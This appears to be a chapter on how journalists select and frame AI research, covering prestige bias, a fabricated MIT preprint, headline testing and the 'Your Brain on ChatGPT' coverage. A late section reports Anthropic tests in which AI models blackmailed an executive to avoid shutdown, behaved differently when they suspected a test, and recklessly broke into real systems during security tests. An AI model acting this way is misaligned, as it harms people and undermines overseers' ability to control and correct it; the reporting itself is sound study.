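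Journalists often explain their choices as a gut feeling. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether that feeling can be put into words. The data include press releases that 17 news outlets did or did not pick up, and other signs of journalistic success, such as a place on a news site's home page. The researchers first trained models on the texts, then on scores for criteria that a person could write down. In journalism, the written criteria accounted for at least 85% of what the models could predict. Most of the predictable part of news judgement can therefore be put into words, but the figure excludes whatever the models could not predict.

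### Why prediction does not show cause

Whether a paper had a press release was the most useful feature for predicting coverage in the 2016 data, but that does not prove that issuing one wins coverage. Press offices choose papers they expect reporters to like, so many of those papers would have done better than average anyway, though a release very probably helps as well. To separate the two effects, a press office would have to choose at random which of its suitable papers to promote, and few universities would agree to leave good papers unannounced. MacLaughlin and colleagues did not include authors' names or universities, so any advantage of a famous institution may be hidden in the other features.

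A paper that has been on television will get more tweets afterwards, because people post links to news stories. Siravuri and Alhoori used total social media counts without separating posts made before the news coverage from those made after, so their program could be detecting the results of coverage rather than its causes.

### Whether the label "AI" helps

None of these studies tested whether calling something "AI" makes reporters more likely to cover it, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In the 2016 data, no term for AI is among the words that best predicted coverage, and computer science did badly. But that was six years before ChatGPT, and reporters' interest in AI has grown enormously since.

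The arXiv study weakly suggests that the technology matters less to newsworthiness than the people it affects. Nishal and Diakopoulos included five papers from each of 11 categories. The 20 papers the program ranked most newsworthy included four from "Computers and Society" and four from "Human-Computer Interaction", but only one from "Artificial Intelligence". These rankings don't show what reporters actually covered, and five papers per category is very few. Many papers outside the "Artificial Intelligence" category were also about AI in the everyday sense, since language, vision and machine learning have their own categories.

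The effect of the AI label probably depends on the outlet. At a section like Neural, nearly every pitch is about AI, so the label doesn't make a paper stand out, and the editor wants to know what the system does. At a general newspaper, a paper on predicting floods competes with other science news, and the word "AI" may bring it to a technology reporter who has space to fill. It may also put off a reporter who is sceptical about AI, as the Missouri interviews suggest. The growth in AI coverage cannot settle whether the label helps, because it does not show how the same flood paper would have fared if its authors had called their method a statistical model.

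## Famous institutions and famous names

Many reporters treat a well-known university, employer or author as a sign that a paper is good, because they can see where its authors work in seconds, while finding out whether the experiments are sound may take days and the help of an outside expert. In *When prestige trumps quality in science reporting*, an interview with the journalism researcher Alice Fleerackers, Ely writes that journal reputation and "perceived prestige" often shape which studies reporters choose.

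Favoring papers from famous institutions is partly reasonable. A leading university hires from a large pool of applicants, and colleagues there may catch a mistake before a paper goes out. The university also has a reputation to protect and an office that investigates complaints. Some AI research can only come from a few employers, since outsiders rarely know how OpenAI or Google trained their newest models.

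A famous university's name is a much weaker guide to a single paper than to a large group of papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of papers from famous universities hold up when other researchers repeat the work, and 50% of other papers do. A reporter who knows nothing else about two papers should pick the one from the famous university, but it still has a 40% chance of not holding up. Spending an hour checking how the researchers ran the experiment would probably help more.

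Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi used machine learning to study which psychology findings are likely to hold up when repeated. According to Times Higher Education's *Papers that get more media coverage 'less likely to replicate'* (2023), the prestige of an author's university had no association with replication, but the author's own experience and publication record did. If AI research is similar, an author's record would be a better guide for reporters than the university's name. AI may differ, because some experiments need more computing power than most universities can afford.

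Reporters may also care less about prestige when they have better information. According to The Journalist's Resource, *How Do Science Journalists Evaluate Psychology Research?* reports an experiment in which 181 journalists, most of them in the United States, read descriptions of fictitious studies. The studies differed in the number of participants, how representative the participants were, the strength of the statistical result and the prestige of the researcher's university. Only the number of participants had a robust influence on how trustworthy the journalists found a study.

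That is encouraging, but the journalists could see the number of participants, and an AI abstract seldom includes a figure that is so easy to judge. The journalists were also rating studies they had been given. Prestige may matter more earlier, when a reporter decides which of fifty press releases to open.

### How much more coverage top universities get

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*, linked 20.9 million journal articles published between 2012 and 2019 to Altmetric's records of news stories and tweets. News outlets covered 3.3% of the articles, while Twitter users mentioned 27.5%. Most of the articles in the news (81.8%) also appeared on Twitter, but only 9.8% of those on Twitter made the news.

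The researchers then ranked universities using a global list from *U.S. News*. The table gives the top 50 universities' share of each total.

| Total | Share of the top 50 universities |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 21.3% |
| Citations received | 31.3% |
| Twitter coverage | 30.5% |
| News coverage | 42.7% |

On these figures, a paper from a top-50 university was about 2.8 times as likely to make the news as a paper from anywhere else, and about 1.6 times as likely to appear on Twitter. Better research could explain some of this, since papers from the top 50 were also cited more on average. Their share of Twitter coverage roughly matches their share of citations, but their share of news coverage is much larger. The table understates the top universities' advantage on Twitter, though, because their share of attention there rose when the researchers gave more weight to accounts with more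 followers.

To test whether the name itself mattered, Yang and colleagues controlled for each paper's citations, novelty, field, journal and year, the size and gender mix of the team, and the authors' career length and earlier citations. A university's rank still strongly predicted coverage, and the gap between high and low ranks was about twice as large in the news as on Twitter. Similarly, papers in the 50 highest-ranked journals were almost seven times as likely as the average paper to make the news, but only twice as likely to appear on Twitter.

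The researchers did not control for press releases, which were the best single predictor of coverage in MacLaughlin and colleagues' data. Wealthy universities probably issue more of them, so part of the advantage may come from a good press office rather than from reporters' respect for the name. Citations are also an imperfect control for a paper's quality. Evidence from the 1978 newspaper strike suggested that news coverage brings citations, and other researchers may cite a paper partly because of where it comes from. Both effects would make papers from famous universities look better than they are, so controlling for citations would hide some of the advantage of the name.

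One result suggests that reporters use famous names as a substitute for knowledge about a paper. When news outlets mentioned a paper more than a year after publication, they favoured the most elite universities less than they did with new papers. Yang and colleagues suggest that journalists use prestige as an "information cue" for a new paper and need it less once its importance is clear. AI reporters mostly write about papers that are a few days old, before their importance is clear.

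The papers in the news were also more cited and, judging by their combinations of references, more novel, so reporters were not choosing by name alone. Papers in the most cited tenth of their field were 3.8 times as common in the news as among all papers. Of the papers in the news, 2.7% had no citations, compared with 27.3% of all papers.

Some of this looks like good judgement. Papers that made the news within a year of publication were 17 percentage points more likely than similar papers to end up in the most cited 5% of their field. Reporters may have recognised important work early, the coverage may have brought citations, or both. But neither citations nor novelty shows that a finding is correct. In the psychology study, papers with more media coverage were less likely to replicate. Times Higher Education quotes the study's authors as saying that the media have an incentive to report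 "counterintuitive and eye-catching results".

News outlets also gave less coverage to papers by all-women teams, and to papers by mixed-gender teams whose first and last authors were both women, even after the researchers allowed for how much coverage each author usually received. The gap for all-women teams was much smaller on Twitter. Software inferred the authors' gender from their full names.

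The study covers only journal articles, so it misses most AI papers, and its data end three years before ChatGPT. The preference for famous universities probably extends to AI. It could be stronger there, because a new preprint doesn't have a journal's reputation behind it, and the only names a reporter can go by are those of the authors and their employers.

### Papers from companies

AI researchers often work for companies. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, compared the Altmetric attention scores of AI papers published in journals and at conferences since 2012. About 72,000 of the papers came from universities, 1,500 from companies and 3,800 from teams that included both.

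Company papers had an average score of 28.6, against 12.0 for university papers and 12.9 for papers by mixed teams. The median was 3 in all three groups, however, so a typical company paper attracted no more attention than a typical university paper. Only 294 company papers had a score, and one of them scored 3,051. Without it, the company average would fall to about 18.

Similar shares of company and university papers also had any score at all, about 20% and 18%. Altmetric creates no entry for a paper that nobody mentions. Färber and Tampakis also compared the papers by rank, so that one famous paper could not distort the result. Company papers still did slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. About 11% of company papers were in the top fifth for both attention and citations, compared with 6% of university papers.

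Company papers had almost five times as many citations on average as university papers. Google wrote nearly one in seven of the company papers but received most of their citations. Without Google, the company average fell by more than half but stayed above the university average. In the same comparison for electrical engineering, Färber and Tampakis found no such advantage for companies. The extra attention seems to go to a few large technology companies rather than to companies in general, and the study cannot show whether the cause is better research, bigger computers or better publicity.

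### Whom reporters name and quote

Reporters also choose which people appear in a story. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited academics working on AI in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States between 1980 and 2019. The ten most mentioned academics in each country accounted for 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, but less than a tenth of the citations. More than half of the 300 had no mentions.

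Ties to industry predicted mentions, but citations did not. Academics with such ties made up 16% of the group and had 18.3% of the citations but 64.8% of the mentions. Companies have large publicity departments, which may explain some of the difference. Companies also like to hire academics who are already well known, so the fame could have come before the industry ties.

Journalists also return to the same experts out of habit. One British technology journalist told the institute that broadcasters who find a good speaker "stick to them for maybe too long". Some reporters admitted reusing quotations from other outlets' stories or from press releases, so an academic who appears in one article is likely to appear in several more.

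The group of reporters is small as well. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of four British and American outlets in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles on AI. The paper's own analysis covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites. Coverage of AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, and experts and political leaders became more prominent in it. Reporters may have found new experts or quoted the usual ones more often. The institute's figures end in 2019, so they cannot show which happened.

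A reporter can also cover a paper without naming anyone who wrote it. Peng, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2020), in *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities*, studied 223,587 stories that 288 American outlets ran about 100,486 papers. They checked whether each story named the first, last or corresponding author, and used software to infer the likely ethnic origin of each name.

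On average, each of these authors had a 41% chance of being named in a story. The chance was 4.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower for authors with East Asian or African names than for those with British names, even when the outlet, journal and topic were the same. This means reporters left out roughly one in eight of the mentions they would otherwise have made.

Distance explains part of the gap, because an American reporter may struggle to arrange a call with someone in Beijing. But among authors who worked in the United States, those with Chinese names were still 4.8 percentage points less likely to be named. Reporters were also more likely to replace East Asian and African names with a phrase such as "researchers at the University of Michigan". Time zones and worries about an author's English are unlikely to explain this substitution, since a reporter can copy a name from a paper without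 an interview. Some outlets reprint press releases, though, and may have copied the omission from a press office. The researchers say their method cannot prove discrimination.

The pattern matters for AI because many of its researchers have Chinese names. Six of the ten universities with the most AI papers in Färber and Tampakis's data are Chinese. When a story doesn't name the authors, the university or company gets the credit and becomes a little better known.

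When Peng, Teplitskiy and Jurgens compared papers on the same topics, they found no gap between men and women in how often news stories named them. This fits with Yang and colleagues' finding that news outlets choose fewer papers by all-women teams, because that gap arises earlier. Once outlets have chosen a paper, they seem to name its female authors about as often as its male ones.

### An MIT student's paper on AI and materials

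In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who develop new materials. The scientists specified the properties they wanted in a material, and the tool suggested recipes.

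According to the paper, scientists who had the tool discovered more materials, filed more patents and produced more prototypes. The best researchers nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. In a survey, the scientists were broadly unhappy with the tool, and one felt that "much of my education is now worthless".

Economists had very little evidence of this kind, and two of MIT's best-known economists were delighted with the paper. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, doubts that AI will do much for productivity and fears that it will increase inequality. David Autor hopes for the opposite. In the *Wall Street Journal* story *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, Lahart (2024) presented the paper as a challenge to both of them. Acemoglu called it "fantastic", and Autor said he was "floored".

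Testimony to Congress cited the paper in the month it appeared, and Futurism lists *Nature* and *The Atlantic* among the outlets that covered it. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* traces its spread as far as the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for American lawmakers. The names helped attract at least one reader. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogged about the research, said the *Journal* story caught his attention partly because its photograph showed the student between two economists whose work he had followed for years.

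MIT promoted the *Journal* story on its website on 10 January 2025. The news item, *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (Daniel, 2025), said both professors had "raved" about the research. Five days earlier, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had emailed the professors to question the paper's integrity.

In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*Journal*, November 2025), Dugan and Lahart reported Elkan's reasons for doubting the study. The tool seemed too good for when the company had supposedly introduced it. Elkan knew of only two American materials companies with as many scientists as the study described, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success secret.

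The professors looked into the complaint and took it to MIT, which began a confidential review in February. On 16 May MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the paper's findings. MIT declined to publish the outcome of its review, citing privacy law, but said the author was no longer at the university.

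Dugan and Lahart write that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the entire study. Both 3M and Corning told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him. The reporters also compared two drafts from 2024. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in the April draft to 221 in the September one, and the share of ideas that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

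Toner-Rodgers did not answer the *Journal*'s messages. He had told other students that the data were real and came from a large company, but that he had faked a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. Separately, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it, and Corning won control of it.

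### What the names did, and which checks were missing

Lahart's 2024 story shows how badly the sensible routine of asking experts for comment can go wrong. He got comments on the paper from two leading economists who disagree about AI, which is more than many science stories offer. But Dugan and Lahart describe them as the student's mentors, and the student thanked them in a footnote, so they were not independent. As experts in labour markets, they could judge how much the results would matter if true, but a materials scientist could have better judged whether the experiment was plausible.

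The professors' department took integrity and rigour for granted, according to Dugan and Lahart, who say its economists have since discussed examining students' raw data. The *Journal* therefore relied on professors who had relied on their student, and each new endorsement made the paper look more credible without adding any evidence.

Outsiders found many of the problems by reading the paper. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, an article in the newsletter The BS Detector, asks why a company would run a randomised trial on its own employees and then give the data to a first-year student instead of publishing the results itself. It adds that even large research companies employ only a small fraction of their scientists to discover materials. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the experiment supposedly began in 2020, years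 before Toner-Rodgers started his doctorate, and asks why his supervisor was not a co-author. The lack of a co-author is a weaker sign than the others, since economics students often write papers alone.

These objections are easier to see once somebody has said the paper may be false. Even so, a reporter could have asked a materials scientist to read it, or asked the student for the company's name in confidence and then called its press office.

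Two calls, to 3M and Corning, would probably have stopped the story in December 2024. The reporter would have had to find the phone numbers independently, because anyone who controlled corningresearch.com could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning. Toner-Rodgers has admitted to faking the agreement, so asking to see it would not have helped.

The case cannot show how much coverage the paper would have had without MIT, Acemoglu and Autor. A hopeful and surprising result about AI and jobs would have interested reporters anyway, and some of the attention came before the *Journal* story. The paper's prominence also helped to correct the record. Elkan was emailed the paper around the time that *Nature* and the *Journal* were covering it, and he knew whom to write to. MIT said it made its doubts public partly because the paper had become so prominent in discussions among researchers.

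## How headlines are written and what they change

The editor who writes a headline may know the research only from the reporter's story. One article can have a full headline above the text, a shorter one on the home page, and others for phone alerts and social media. Many websites test different versions on their readers before choosing one.

### How outlets test headlines

Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, left an unusually complete record of such tests. It specialised in uplifting stories and at its peak reached more people than the *New York Times*. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, from which they picked the most promising. The site showed each visitor one of these at random, and the editors compared them by click-through rate:

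click-through rate = clicks ÷ number of times the site showed the headline

For a story about a little girl and some cartoons, the headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, compared with 0.66% for one containing "Something Incredibly Troubling". An editor can see from these rates which wording draws more people in, but not whether they read to the end or understood the story.

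*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used Upworthy's records to study which words bring clicks. It covered 12,448 tests from 2013 to 2015, in which the site showed 53,699 headlines 205 million times and readers clicked 2.8 million times. The researchers had to register their predictions and methods before they received this data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They counted positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "wrong", and allowed for the length and difficulty of each headline.

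In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are small relative changes. At the average rate of 1.39%, a headline shown 10,000 times gets 139 clicks, and one negative word adds about three more.

No editor could detect an effect this small in one test. The average headline in the data got about 52 clicks. Two equally attractive headlines could easily end up ten clicks apart by chance, so editors who always keep the one with more clicks are choosing partly at random.

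Robertson and colleagues found that sad words in headlines raised clicks and joyful words lowered them, as they had predicted. But words about fear also lowered clicks, and words about anger had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that people click in private but share in public, so frightening stories may spread through sharing even if they get fewer clicks.

Upworthy assigned the headlines to visitors at random, but its editors chose the words, so a headline with "awful" in it may differ from the others tested in other ways too. Upworthy's style was also unusual, and its click-through rates fell over the years, perhaps because readers tired of it.

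Readers also preferred headlines with common words and a more readable style in more than 30,000 experiments at the *Washington Post* and Upworthy. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers analysed the experiments, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Reading dies in complexity* (2024), which has extracts from their article in *Science Advances*. In a follow-up experiment, members of the public paid more attention to the simpler headlines and processed them more deeply. Journalists did not share the preference, as the title of Harvard Kennedy School's *Readers prefer simpler headlines unless they are journalists* indicates. Editors may therefore misjudge which headlines readers will click on, which is a good reason to test them.

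Qualifications make a headline longer and often more technical, though a short, plain headline can still be accurate. "ChatGPT weakens your brain" is much simpler than a headline about the brain signals of 54 people writing timed essays, and an editor who tests headlines by clicks has little reason to keep the longer one.

### What readers remember

A headline can mislead without being false. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) studied headlines that stressed a minor point of a story. In one experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian students read invented stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Each story reported a small recent rise and a larger long-term fall. Half of the students saw a headline about the fall, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary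 Rate", and half saw one about the rise, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, the first group scored 58% on average and the second 46%.

According to a *New Yorker* article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), students who read factual stories with misleading headlines still drew sensible conclusions, because they noticed the mismatch with the story and corrected for it. Headlines on opinion pieces did not affect students' memory. In another experiment, 47 students read crime stories illustrated with a photograph of one person involved. They thought less well of a victim in the photograph when the headline was about the criminal.

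Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane ran larger experiments, partly with science news, for *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. In one of them, 1,674 Americans saw a headline from one of three stories, either alone or with the article. For a story about a treatment that had removed HIV from some mice, the accurate headline was "Researchers eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice". In the exaggerated one, which a real outlet had published, researchers had eliminated HIV "from the genomes of living animals". Other participants saw the exaggerated claim phrased as a question.

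Participants then answered three true-or-false questions about the facts. People who saw only an accurate headline got about 1.7 right, and people who saw only an exaggerated one got 1.1. Reading the article closed about two thirds of that gap. People who saw only a headline phrased as a question did as badly as those who saw only an exaggerated one. The test itself probably causes some of the gap, since an accurate headline can contain the answer to a question. An earlier experiment with 629 people and a story about white wine and skin cancer gave weaker results, and those who read the whole story understood it about equally well whichever headline they saw.

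The effects are modest, and all of these studies measured memory or understanding shortly after reading. None of them tested headlines about AI.

### Hooks in AI headlines

Many AI headlines warn of harm to the reader. In summer 2025 Fox News ran the headline "ChatGPT could be silently rewiring your brain", and InsideHook promised in *A Recent Study Has Alarming News* to explain what ChatGPT "Does to Your Brain". The word "your" applies a result about a few dozen volunteers to everyone who uses ChatGPT. Berkeley's headline about ten minutes of AI use did the same in October 2026.

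Some headlines announce that a machine has beaten people. In January 2018 *Newsweek* published "Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk". Software from the Chinese company Alibaba had scored 82.44 on a reading test, against 82.30 for people. The test involved no robots, and every answer was a phrase that the software could copy from a short passage.

A famous university is often the subject of a headline, or close to it. *Time* covered a preprint in June 2025 under the headline "ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills, According to a New MIT Study", and the technology site The Decoder covered the same preprint under "MIT study shows cognitive debt through ChatGPT".

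Some headlines use verbs that normally describe people. In July 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* sent readers an alert that ChatGPT had "admitted" to fuelling a man's delusions in a "stunning moment of self reflection". A critic objected that chatbots cannot reflect on themselves, and that such wording moves blame from the company to its product (summarised by labrador in *Media Anthropomorphism of AI Chatbots Obscures Corporate Accountability for Harm*). A chatbot asked to explain what it did wrong will usually write something that sounds like a confession, so the text is weak evidence that it recognised a fault.

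Wording that makes AI sound human seems to be less common in the news than critics might expect. According to News From The States, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University searched news writing from around the world for verbs that have this effect, and were surprised to find that journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms. In context, even "learns" did not always make the software sound human.

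*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5% of the articles about language models presented the technology as acting by itself. Only 8.8% used words that imply a mind, and these articles made up 0.8% of all the AI articles in the collection. Both studies covered whole articles, so they do not show how often headlines and alerts use verbs that normally describe people.

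There is little evidence on whether the verbs change what readers believe. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products in either human-like or neutral wording, and found that overall the human-like wording did not make people trust the products more. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found that describing a system as an agent instead of a tool made people see it as more human and changed how they divided responsibility for its work. That supports the complaint about blame, but neither study used news stories.

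### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) gave headline writers material for several of these hooks. The 206-page preprint, subtitled "Accumulation of Cognitive Debt when Using an AI Assistant for Essay Writing Task", appeared on arXiv on 10 June 2025. Its lead author, Nataliya Kosmyna, works at the MIT Media Lab.

The researchers studied 54 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston. They assigned 18 to write essays with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. In each of three sessions over several months, participants had 20 minutes to answer an SAT essay question, such as whether a perfect society is possible. Only 18 people returned for an optional fourth session, in which nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and nine who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT.

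The table compares what the researchers did with the wording in their paper and in the media.

| What the researchers did | Wording in the paper | Wording in the media |
|---|---|---|
| Compared brain signals between the groups | ChatGPT users had "the weakest connectivity" | "silently rewiring your brain" |
| Followed the groups through three essays | ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed" | "It's official, ChatGPT is hurting students" |
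| Asked two teachers to mark the essays | Some essays seemed "soulless" | "lazier, unoriginal, and soulless" |
| Had nine ChatGPT users write one essay unaided | "under-engagement" | "lingering mental sluggishness" |

Sainani and Nuzzo, two statisticians who present the podcast Normal Curves, collected these media phrases and checked the claims behind them against the preprint. (Both use ChatGPT in their work and were about to teach a webinar on it, a possible bias that they disclosed.)

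**Connectivity.** The participants wore caps with 32 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which measures tiny changes in voltage at the scalp. The BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* borrows a comparison of EEG to microphones outside a baseball stadium, which pick up the crowd's cheers but not what anyone is saying. For every pair of electrodes, the researchers calculated how well the signal at one predicted the signal at the other, and they called the result connectivity.

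Brain connectivity measured during a task cannot show that anything has been rewired. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity is not necessarily good or bad. It can mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Pasting and editing text is also a different task from typing an essay from scratch, so some difference in the signals is unsurprising.

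A thread on X, which the BS Detector says had about 17 million impressions in a day, reported a 47% reduction in brain connectivity. The number probably comes from one comparison in the preprint. In one band of brain-wave frequencies, the unaided group had significantly stronger signals for 79 pairs of electrodes and the ChatGPT group for 42. That is 47% fewer pairs, not a 47% reduction in connectivity. The other 871 of the 992 pairs, counting each direction separately, showed no significant difference.

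Even the number of real differences between the groups is uncertain. The researchers compared three groups on 992 pairs in ten frequency bands, which makes nearly 30,000 tests. If the groups did not differ at all, about 5% of the tests, or 1,500, would still be significant at the usual threshold. Sainani and Nuzzo counted about 1,700 significant results. The preprint mentions a correction for multiple tests but does not explain how the researchers applied it. If they corrected all the tests together, 1,700 would be far more than expected by chance. If they corrected only some of them, much of the pattern could be noise.

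The clearest difference was in memory. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups. But only two ChatGPT users could not do so in the second session, and five in the third. Those numbers do not fit the word "consistently" in the abstract, or the idea of a debt that accumulates.

In the preprint *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add that people who used a search engine were as good at quoting their essays as people who had no help. This doesn't fit well with the idea that mental effort falls as outside help increases. They also point out that remembering a sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the argument.

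The word "soulless" came from the teachers, who found that some essays had nearly perfect language but lacked personal insight. The teachers did not know the purpose of the experiment, and the preprint does not show that the essays they disliked came from the ChatGPT group. They scored every essay, so the researchers could have compared the groups' scores, but Sainani and Nuzzo found no such comparison.

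**Lasting effects.** The last session is the most relevant to the idea of debt because it is the only one in which ChatGPT users had to work without ChatGPT. The nine people in that group had chosen to come back, so they may not be typical. They were also writing about a topic for the second time, and the neuroscientist Adam Green told Scientific American that this could explain some of the difference. Sainani and Nuzzo found that the researchers had compared these nine with other people, not with their own earlier recordings, so the analysis cannot show that anyone's brain became less active.

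The nine who switched to ChatGPT also had an increase in connectivity. Green thought this was the opposite of what one might expect, and no headline in the table reflects it.

### The errors and the sample size

The preprint also has errors that a careful reader could find with simple arithmetic. One chart shows 63 people with high school degrees in a study of 54. Charts of how similar the essays were include 69 essays from the ChatGPT group, 48 from the search group and 44 from the unaided group, though three sessions should have produced 54 from each. A chart of the last session shows groups that were not in the study's design. Stanković and colleagues found that the results and discussion sections contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in that session.

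Stanković and colleagues calculated that the researchers would have needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A smaller study can miss real effects, and those it does find tend to look larger than they are. These criticisms do not show that using ChatGPT has no effect on how people learn to write. The critics mostly praised the experiment's ambition and the amount of data, and the BS Detector stressed that the paper was not fraudulent, unlike the MIT paper on AI and materials.

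### Whether the paper invited the headlines

The authors were unhappy with much of the coverage. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" to the question of whether language models make people dumber. They ask journalists not to use "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm", "damage", "passivity" or "trimming". They also list "brain scans", "impact negatively", "terrifying findings" and the claim that the models "make you stop thinking" as language to avoid. They explain that the paper does not use this vocabulary.

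The request to avoid "brain damage" and "brain rot" was reasonable, since the experiment measured neither. It was much less reasonable for "impact negatively", because the study's own website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT users performed worse than the unaided group "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring". A reporter who believed that could hardly avoid concluding that the effect was negative.

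The paper's title, "Your Brain on ChatGPT", echoes a 1980s American anti-drug advertisement that used an egg frying in a pan to represent "your brain on drugs". The blog post *Seriously?*, on Neon Vagabond, complained of scare tactics in the style of DARE, an American drug education programme for schools. The words "accumulation" and "debt" both suggest a harm that grows and must be paid for later. Reporters found both the word "your" and the idea of lasting damage to thinking on the paper's first page.

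The researchers later seem to have recognised part of the problem. Neon Vagabond quotes an earlier summary of the study in which the results showed "a likely decrease in learning skills". On the website, the researchers now call the study preliminary and refer to "any potential changes in learning skills". They also warn that the work has not been peer-reviewed and may not apply to other tasks. The new descriptions are much better, but many reporters had written their stories from the older ones.

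The website also lists outlets that the researchers thought had avoided sensational claims, including *Time*. Yet Andrew Chow's story in *Time* reported that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay" and that the technology "could actually harm learning", using one of the words the researchers had asked reporters to avoid. He did mention the small sample. *Scientific American* was more careful, using a subtitle in which scientists warned against reading too much into the experiment.

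The media and the authors therefore share the blame. "Silently rewiring" and the 47% came from the media and social media, and neither follows from the preprint. But the authors themselves suggested, on evidence from nine people, that ChatGPT has a lasting negative effect. In September 2026, *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for people who rely on chatbots, still cited the MIT study for "lingering effects", though it labeled the study a preprint.

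### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests on 16 AI models from several companies. The researchers invented a company and told each model that it managed the company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model threatened to reveal the affair.

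Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of test runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few choices other than failing at their goal or doing harm, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often the models blackmail people in real use.

The headlines mostly left out the invented company. TechCrunch ran "Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail". A month earlier, after Anthropic reported a similar test of Claude Opus 4 alone, the BBC had published "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The present tense and "will" make an experimental result sound like habitual behavior. Both articles gave more detail, but people who saw only the headlines could reasonably have thought that an AI system had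 blackmailed a real person.

The models may sometimes have treated the situation as a test. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was probably being tested. This difference makes the result more worrying, though what a model writes about its situation doesn't reliably show what drives its behaviour.

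Later incidents support the general warning but not the headlines. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The cases confirm that models can do harm outside invented scenarios. They did not involve blackmail, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so they are not evidence that a model in ordinary use would threaten someone to avoid being shut down.

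## Reporting on preprints

"The Illusion of Thinking", "Your Brain on ChatGPT" and the Berkeley study of ten minutes with a chatbot were all preprints when reporters first wrote about them. A reporter who finds a preprint has to decide whether to cover it now or wait, and what to tell readers about its status.

### From arXiv columns to the pandemic

Reporters who cover physics and computing were used to preprints long before COVID-19. For years, *MIT Technology Review* ran a column called "Emerging Technology from the arXiv", in which it picked new papers from the server and explained them to general readers. Few people objected, since a mistaken paper about galaxies or neural networks was unlikely to harm anyone's health.

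Medical reporters were more cautious. Before the pandemic, preprints on bioRxiv, the main server for biology, received very little coverage compared with journal articles, according to *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*. *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2023) cites Associated Press guidance among the sources that discouraged reporters from using preprints.

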